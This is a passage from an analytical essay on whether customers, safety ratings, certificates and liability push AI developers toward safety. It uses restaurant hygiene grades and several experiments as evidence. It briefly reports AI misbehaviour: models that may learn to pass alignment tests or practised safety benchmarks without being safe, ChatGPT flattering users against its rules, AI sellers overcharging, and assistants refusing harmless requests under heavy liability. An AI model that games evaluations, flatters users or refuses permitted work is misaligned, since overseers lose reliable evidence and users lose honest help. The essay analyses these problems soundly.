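A subscriber might reasonably leave the checking to experts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the part on misalignment.

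In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable successor may therefore not be as safe. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

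Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led some readers of the internal version to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a customer who read the whole public version would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report and couldn't examine the company's systems. METR had much wider access for another review, published in November, on the automation of AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and even with extensive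 private data it couldn't determine whether they had.

More access may not solve this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. A mechanic can tell a car owner whether the brakes work, but AI specialists still disagree about how to test for this risk.

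Anthropic's openness to METR is still a better signal than its training delay. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review, but it let METR publish the unflattering review without redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff work computers, office space and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. A developer with something to hide would have much more to lose from this arrangement than a careful one. But no published figures indicate that subscribers noticed the access or the criticism.

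### Why Claude grew

Visits to Claude grew sharply over the year, which could be taken as proof that customers reward safety. The figures below are Similarweb's worldwide estimates, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*.

| Claude, millions per month | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 148 | 950 |
| Website visitors | 16.8 | 111 |
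| Returning website visitors | 10.4 | 82.5 |
| App users | 9.1 | 157 |
| App downloads | 1.8 | 17.7 |

People are also staying longer. Similarweb estimates that 45% of new users of Claude's website still use it six months later, up from 25%. These figures leave out businesses that build their own software on Claude, which bring in almost half of Anthropic's reported revenue.

The timing of the growth is some evidence that reputation caused it. About 86% of the rise in monthly website visits between January and April came in March and April, after the Pentagon dispute, though some of the new visitors were probably only curious. Website visits levelled off from May, but the apps kept growing.

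Reputation explains the improvement in retention less well. Digiday reports Apptopia's estimate that Claude's churn fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. Nearly all of that period came before the dispute. Apptopia also estimated Grok's churn in the United States at 36%, in the same quarter as the scandal over its sexualised images. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same users, but low churn is unlikely to reflect a reputation for safety when Grok had it too. People more likely stayed with Claude because the product had improved.

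Coding is Claude's most obvious attraction, since programmers can judge the quality of its code themselves and Claude did far better among programmers in Zou's survey than among users in general. Since May, part of the growth on Claude's website has come from the pages for developers and businesses.

The traffic data don't rule out that television advertising may have brought people to Claude. Only 0.46% of visits came through paid links, which shows that Anthropic didn't buy many clicks. But 73.6% of visits were direct, for example from people typing in the address, and that would include anyone who did so after seeing Anthropic's Super Bowl advert.

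Anthropic's image improved in March, though mostly relative to OpenAI's. Pulsar scores brands out of 100 on how positively people talk about them online. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 and OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The gap between them grew by 8.9 points, 6.2 of which came from OpenAI's fall. Anthropic seems to have gained more from the damage to OpenAI's reputation than from new admiration for its own caution.

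Publicity most likely brought many people to Claude in the spring, and its quality kept them there. Anthropic's reputation for responsibility probably helped, since Zou's respondents ranked it above OpenAI and Google for trustworthiness. How much it helped is unknown, and finding out would require a survey of people who switched.

### Customers who object to safeguards

The reasons people give for leaving Claude have little to do with danger. *5 Reasons Why Users Ditch Claude* (Adorno, 2026) lists limits on use even for paying subscribers, weak image and video features, and a tendency to lecture. The article gives no figures for how common each complaint is.

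It also describes a protest over a safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future models would add an invisible watermark to the text they write, so that others could tell AI was involved. The watermark doesn't identify the user, but some users said on social media that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Adorno suspects that some of them were afraid of getting caught using AI when they had said they weren't.

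The watermark is another example of an externality, because teachers and readers gain from it while the subscriber gains nothing and may lose an advantage. Anthropic introduced it to comply with European law, which will require the same of the other major assistants, so customers who switch to one won't avoid watermarks for long. Without that law, Anthropic would have risked losing customers to any rival that didn't use watermarks.

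### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Other companies have adopted several practices that Anthropic promotes. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its 2023 policy, and that some developers later built comparable filters against biological weapons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies.

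This is good evidence that safety practices spread, but it doesn't show that customers caused the spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have written their frameworks to reassure governments, to attract staff, or because their own researchers thought they were a good idea. None of these sources identifies a developer that adopted a safeguard because it was losing subscribers to a safer rival. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in 2026 to improve safety, but this followed a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

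Practices that spread voluntarily may still matter a great deal if legislators take them up. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A careful developer can therefore influence its rivals by showing legislators that a rule is workable. Once the rule is law, rivals have to follow it even if customers don't know or care about it.

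Even Amodei doesn't think setting an example is enough to get other companies to slow down. His September essay called for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

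On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California to stop such an agreement, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI supporting Amodei's proposal on 12 September, the day it appeared. The court will have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

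In their complaint, the four plaintiffs treat slower progress as a worse product, as will anyone who chooses an assistant by its ability. They and their lawyers don't speak for millions of subscribers, most of whom have probably never thought about the pace of AI research. The plaintiffs say they aren't against safety. Their lead attorney warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, so they presumably wouldn't object to Anthropic's six-week delay. But the companies' employees say that competition discourages that kind of decision.

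## Labels, ratings and liability in place of the buyer's own judgement

Subscribers who can't judge an AI assistant's safety could rely on someone who can. An inspector or testing organisation could publish safety grades, so that people learn about faults before they choose a product and before anyone is hurt. Alternatively, the law could make developers pay for the harm they cause, which would give them a reason to take care even if no customer read the grades. Both ideas are much older than AI, and some of the best evidence on grades comes from restaurants.

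### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Tasting the food doesn't show diners whether the kitchen is clean, and someone who falls ill two days later may not know which meal caused it. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show diners the results. In November 1997, a local television station used hidden cameras to film dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to introduce grade cards. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a card after each visit. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants with lower scores got a card showing the number.

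Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the change as a natural experiment. They had the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 and, from confidential tax records, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors visited on random dates, and each city in the county decided when to make display compulsory, so at any given time in 1998 some restaurants had cards while similar ones didn't.

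Before restaurants displayed grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at A restaurants and about 0.7% at B restaurants, while revenue at C restaurants fell by about 1%. The average restaurant took in roughly $260,000 a year, so a 5.7% rise was worth nearly $15,000. The average hygiene score also rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years. Much of that came from changes in how the county scored kitchens, and Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points of the rise to compulsory cards.

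In the reputation condition, the cards raised p, the chance that customers learn of a fault, from almost 0 to almost 1. A restaurant with a B then earned about 5% less than it would have with an A. That loss was apparently enough to make restaurants fix faults, perhaps because many were cheap to fix. Inspectors took off five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet.

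The best-known finding was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found it cited in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting restaurant grades elsewhere. But when they extended the hospital data from five years to 26, the finding no longer held. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grade cards were introduced, and cases were already falling. The original method also shows nearly the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

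In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the cards might also have improved kitchens in nearby counties. That is possible, but the outbreak seems a simpler explanation.

The illness figures had also served as a check on the inspectors. An inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner thousands of dollars may be tempted to add two points to the score. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the cards, but it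 is less certain how much cleaner the kitchens became.

*Digitizing Disclosure* reports that customers also responded to hygiene scores in a later experiment in San Francisco. Posting the scores on the review site Yelp reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second.

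Most big AI developers have a brand to protect, as restaurant chains do, but a brand may not replace safety grades. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's name. Grade cards still significantly improved hygiene, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

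Restaurants were an unusually easy case, though. The grade was a single letter that diners saw at the door, just before they chose. An inspector with a thermometer could find the fault in one visit. Nearly everyone wants a clean kitchen, and a dirty one mostly harms the people who eat there. Leslie warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that grades might work less well for health insurers, because customers want different things from them and insurers might work towards the grading criteria instead of providing better care. Grades for AI assistants would have both problems. A parent and a novelist want different things from a content filter, and developers can train a model to do well on a particular test.

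### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small artificial market to see how labels affect the use of AI. They recruited 330 people through Prolific to make 30 decisions each. Participants judged whether a skin photograph showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

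Participants earned about ten cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had earned it. The researchers then replaced all ten systems, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems on the market were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. The scores were true but did not fully separate good systems from bad, because a third of the bad systems also had high scores. These high-scoring bad systems represented products that do well in testing but fail in ordinary use because they learned from poor data. A final group also saw a data-quality score, which let them identify the good systems with certainty.

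The table, calculated from the accuracy figures above, gives the chance of a right answer for someone who uses the labels sensibly and otherwise picks at random.

| Bad systems out of ten | No label | Accuracy label | Accuracy and data-quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

If six systems are bad, a person who is right 55% of the time should use AI only with the accuracy label. If nine are bad, AI isn't worth using even with the label.

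With three or six bad systems in the market, the accuracy label helped participants get about one more right answer in every ten decisions. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The label changed which systems people picked but not how often they used AI.

Without labels, people learned surprisingly little over 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. As a result, they used AI too little in the best market and too much in the worst. Someone using a real assistant can get to know one product over months, but rarely gets such quick and clear feedback, especially about safety.

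Participants with full information could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to AI. As a result, they earned nearly a fifth less than they could have. They may have trusted their own judgement too much, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The group had only 30 people and faced only the market with nine bad systems, so the figure could easily differ elsewhere.

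The experiment tested accuracy, not safety. A participant who picked a bad system lost money within seconds, whereas most users will never experience the dangerous failure that a safety label warns about, and some of the people it affects won't be users of the product. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that people might have underestimated the risk, even with full information, if the good and bad systems had differed in safety instead. The experiment also made the labels free and honest, and sellers couldn't adjust their products to earn a better score.

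### What people would pay for a label

A label costs money to produce, so it also matters whether users would pay for one. In Erlei, Abbas and colleagues' *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to hand over personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins. Some knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

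Participants then bid for a label that would protect them from a leak in a second round. The researchers drew a price at random and sold the label at that price to anyone who had bid at least as much. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they buy the label but not its price.

Nobody should have bid more than 15 coins, because the personalised basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who hadn't bid 13.6. The researchers see these bids as strong demand for trustworthy labels. Unlike Zou's respondents, who chose between hypothetical subscriptions, these people bid real money, although 17.7 coins was only about 35 cents.

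However, the bids are probably a poor measure of how much participants valued privacy. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from a lottery, with no leak involved, and bid about as much. Participants seem to have been paying to avoid a financial risk. The highest permitted bid was 30 coins, so someone with no idea what to bid could also have ended up near 15 by choosing the middle.

Privacy made more difference to people's bids after the leak. People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by around three coins, while those who lost the lottery didn't. If safety labels work the same way, demand for them will be weak where users never find out that they have been harmed.

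The experiment also gives careful developers a reason to want labels. When people knew the exact chance of a leak, about half used the AI, whether or not their data was at stake. When they knew only the vague range, 56% used it in the lottery version, but only 42% did when it involved data about their preferences, and 34% when it involved their age, gender and income. Even a careful developer apparently loses some customers when the privacy risk is vague, and might win them back by giving a believable figure for it.

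### Who rates AI products now

A few non-profits and research projects publish their own ratings of AI products. The ratings for children and teenagers are the most similar to the letter grades that inspectors give restaurants, but ChatGPT's sign-up page shows no grade from an inspector.

Common Sense Media tests AI products using accounts registered to teenagers. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, it used accounts for 13-year-olds linked to a parent and for 17-year-olds with no linked parent, and tested them before and after OpenAI introduced its teen mode in August 2026. Common Sense Media combines scores on general principles with "Red Lines", which set demanding thresholds for especially serious harms. A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear disclosures that a user is in crisis. If teenagers made 10,000 such disclosures to a chatbot each week, it could miss 500 and still pass. The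 organisation defends the threshold by pointing out that people don't catch every case either.

Parents can understand a verdict such as "High Risk" without knowing anything about AI. But they have to look it up, whereas diners in Los Angeles walked past a restaurant's hygiene grade card on their way in.

Common Sense Media also has a partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies it rates. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't seem to have led to good ratings. HubSpot's *OpenAI partners with Common Sense Media* noted that ChatGPT had only three stars out of five on the organisation's site when the partnership was announced. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, and the following month it rated the chatbot an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental-health support.

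KORA, an open-source test of how AI responds to children, uses AI models instead of human testers. One model plays a child talking to the product, and another judges the replies. To rate 11 popular apps, KORA ran four conversations for each of 26 risks, or 104 per app. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but four conversations per risk can miss frequent failures. An app that fails in a quarter of conversations about a risk has a 32% chance of passing all four.

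KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* lists other limits. The simulated child may not talk like a real one, and the tests cover only American English. The conversations are also too short to show a bond building up over weeks, as happened in the Character.AI cases.

Because KORA is free and public, developers can easily run it, change their model's instructions and run it again until the score improves. The changes may well protect real children too. But a high score on a test the developer has practised is weaker evidence of safety than the same score on a new one, and the product may resemble the bad systems that had high accuracy scores in the market experiment. Keeping the questions secret would make practising harder, but outsiders would be less able to check whether the test was any good.

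The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies instead of products. For its AI Safety Index, outside experts review each company's published material and questionnaire answers, then give it letter grades in areas such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic received the best overall grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+. The Institute is funded by donations and has campaigned for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, so a company with a bad grade can easily accuse it of bias. Companies can also improve their grades by publishing more policies, which doesn't necessarily make their models safer.

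### Whether ratings have moved anyone

The clearest examples of a rating changing a choice come from businesses. KORA reports that Pebble, which makes an AI app for children, switched to a different model provider after running the test, and said the results "gave us the data to support the decision". Skolon, an education company, is adding KORA's scores to the screen where its users choose a model. These are KORA's own success stories, and it gives no figures for how many customers any developer lost. Still, a business has more reason than a parent to read test results, and when it switches providers, all its users move at once.

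OpenAI's teen mode appeared ten months after the "High Risk" rating. The rating may have contributed, but OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over deaths. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the mode adds content safeguards, sends parents more notifications and limits how human ChatGPT can seem. It starts automatically for known or suspected teenagers, which matters because Common Sense Media has found that parental controls give little help to most families, who don't understand or don't adopt them. Parents who don't use the controls probably don't read the ratings either, so a rating may protect their children only if it embarrasses the developer into changing the default.

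Common Sense Media (2026) declared Grok unsafe for teenagers on 27 January, nearly two weeks after xAI had put its main restrictions in place, so the rating came too late to have caused them. Anthropic's C+ rating brought no visible increase in customers. Claude's share of web visits rose only after the Super Bowl adverts and the Pentagon dispute, more than six months after the rating.

No published study seems to have measured whether people switch assistants after seeing a safety rating. Jin and Leslie could detect a 5% difference in revenue because they had tax records for thousands of restaurants whose cards appeared at different times. Ratings of AI products reach everyone at once, there are only a few large developers, and none of them publishes comparable figures. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* calls on AI companies to give researchers data on how children use their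 products, which could help show whether ratings have any effect.

### Certificates that few people understand

Even an accurate rating can fail if too few customers know what it means. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which two developers can each offer an ordinary AI model or a more reliable one. The reliable model costs more to supply and answers more slowly. Its developer can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it, and the rest notice only the slower answers.

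Let λ be the share of users who understand the certificate, v the value to each user of having fewer errors, and ℓ the cost to each user of slower answers. On average, the advantage that users see in the reliable model is

λ × v − ℓ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fewer errors are worth $10 a month to each user, slower answers cost each user $2, and the reliable model costs $3 more per user to supply. Each user who switches to it creates a net gain of $5 a month. If everyone understands the certificate, users see an advantage of $8, which exceeds the extra $3 of cost. If only 30% understand it, the average advantage users see is $1, and the developer would earn more by offering the ordinary model. At least half of users have to understand the certificate for the average advantage they see to cover the extra supply cost, and the share has to be higher still for the developer to recover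 what it spent on development and certification.

Zhang and colleagues describe a quality trap, in which both developers offer the ordinary model although society would be better off if one of them offered the reliable one. The developers choose to build the worse model because too few customers would reward the better one. This differs from Akerlof's lemons problem, in which some sellers start out with a bad product to hide.

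A developer can spend more on making its certificate understandable, but only as long as revenue from the extra customers covers the expense. A simple public standard would help more, because it would raise the share of users who understand any developer's certificate. Probably almost no ordinary subscribers understand a long technical document such as Anthropic's risk report.

A minimum standard would work even if nobody understood the certificate, because it would ban the ordinary model. But it would also ban a fast, cheap model for people who only want help with a birthday poem. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer such standards for particular uses, such as medicine and law, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

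Liability changes the developer's costs instead. Suppose a developer offering the ordinary model would pay an average of $3 a month per user in damages for errors that the reliable model would avoid. The reliable model's $3 cost disadvantage then disappears, and it becomes worth offering once 20% of users understand the certificate, compared with 50% without liability.

The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured what share of users understands an AI safety certificate. The model also assumes that users get all the benefits of reliability. Where a safeguard protects strangers, v is close to zero for a self-interested buyer, and the certificate fails even if every user understands it. Liability can still work because those strangers can sue.

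### Liability in a market for expert help

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment that compared liability with letting buyers see what they were getting. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and couldn't tell which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. The seller knew which problem it was and could give an expensive treatment, which cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, or a cheap one, which cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points. Each game lasted one round, so sellers had no reputation to protect.

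In the first set of markets, four AI sellers competed for four AI buyers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, played every role.

| Rule | What the seller may do | AI buyers who entered the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | Give either treatment and charge for either | 0% |
| Verifiability | Give either treatment but charge only for that one | 0% |
| Liability | Charge either price but must solve the problem | 100% |

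With no rule, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. The cheap treatment has a 50% chance of solving the buyer's problem, which is worth 5 points on average. Prices were in whole points, so a buyer who expected this would pay at most 3. The AI sellers asked for more, and every buyer stayed out of the market.

Under verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they got, but not whether it was the one they needed. In theory, a seller can still win their trust by making the same profit on both treatments. For example, if it charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, it earns 1 point either way and has no reason to cheat. Most of the AI sellers set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable. When Erlei told sellers to maximise the total gain to both sides, they did set prices that gave equal profits, but the AI buyers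 still didn't trust them. Much of what AI companies publish about safety is similarly incomplete, since a subscriber can read that a developer tested its model for dangerous behaviour but can't tell whether those were the right tests.

Liability worked because it removed the worst outcome for buyers, a seller leaving their problem unsolved. The only remaining danger was paying the higher price. Sellers usually charged it, but buyers were still better off than if they had stayed out of the market.

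People are more trusting than these AI buyers, often with good reason. When humans played both roles, about 65% of buyers entered the market even with no rule, and only 15% to 20% of sellers overcharged. With AI sellers and no rule, only 44% to 50% of human buyers entered. Under liability, a little under 80% entered, whether the seller was a person or an AI. The complete collapse of the AI markets may therefore be peculiar to one cautious model, but liability also helped the markets with human buyers.

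Disclosing the AI's goal also worked well in a version where human sellers could let an AI decide for them and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers whose AI was told to maximise the total gain attracted most of the business, and the market did very well even without liability. The improvement disappeared when the goals were hidden. Real developers would find this hard to reproduce, because a published goal is only useful if the model follows it. OpenAI's published rules already prohibited flattery when the April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people.

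Liability was also much stronger in the experiment than in court. The software prevented a seller from leaving a problem unsolved, whereas a court acts only after someone has been hurt, has noticed, and has traced the harm to a product. Courts will therefore often miss the same hidden faults that customers miss. But a court, unlike a customer, can order a company to hand over its internal records.

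A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. Anyone who later wins a case against the bankrupt Character.AI will have to share the proceeds of its sale with other creditors.

Zhang and colleagues warn that very heavy liability could keep new companies out of the market and make assistants refuse harmless requests. They suggest reducing liability for developers that earn a certificate by passing an approved audit. Developers would then have a reason to seek the certificate even if no customer understood it. But if the audit were weak, a careless developer could learn to pass it and gain protection from lawsuits as well as a good rating.
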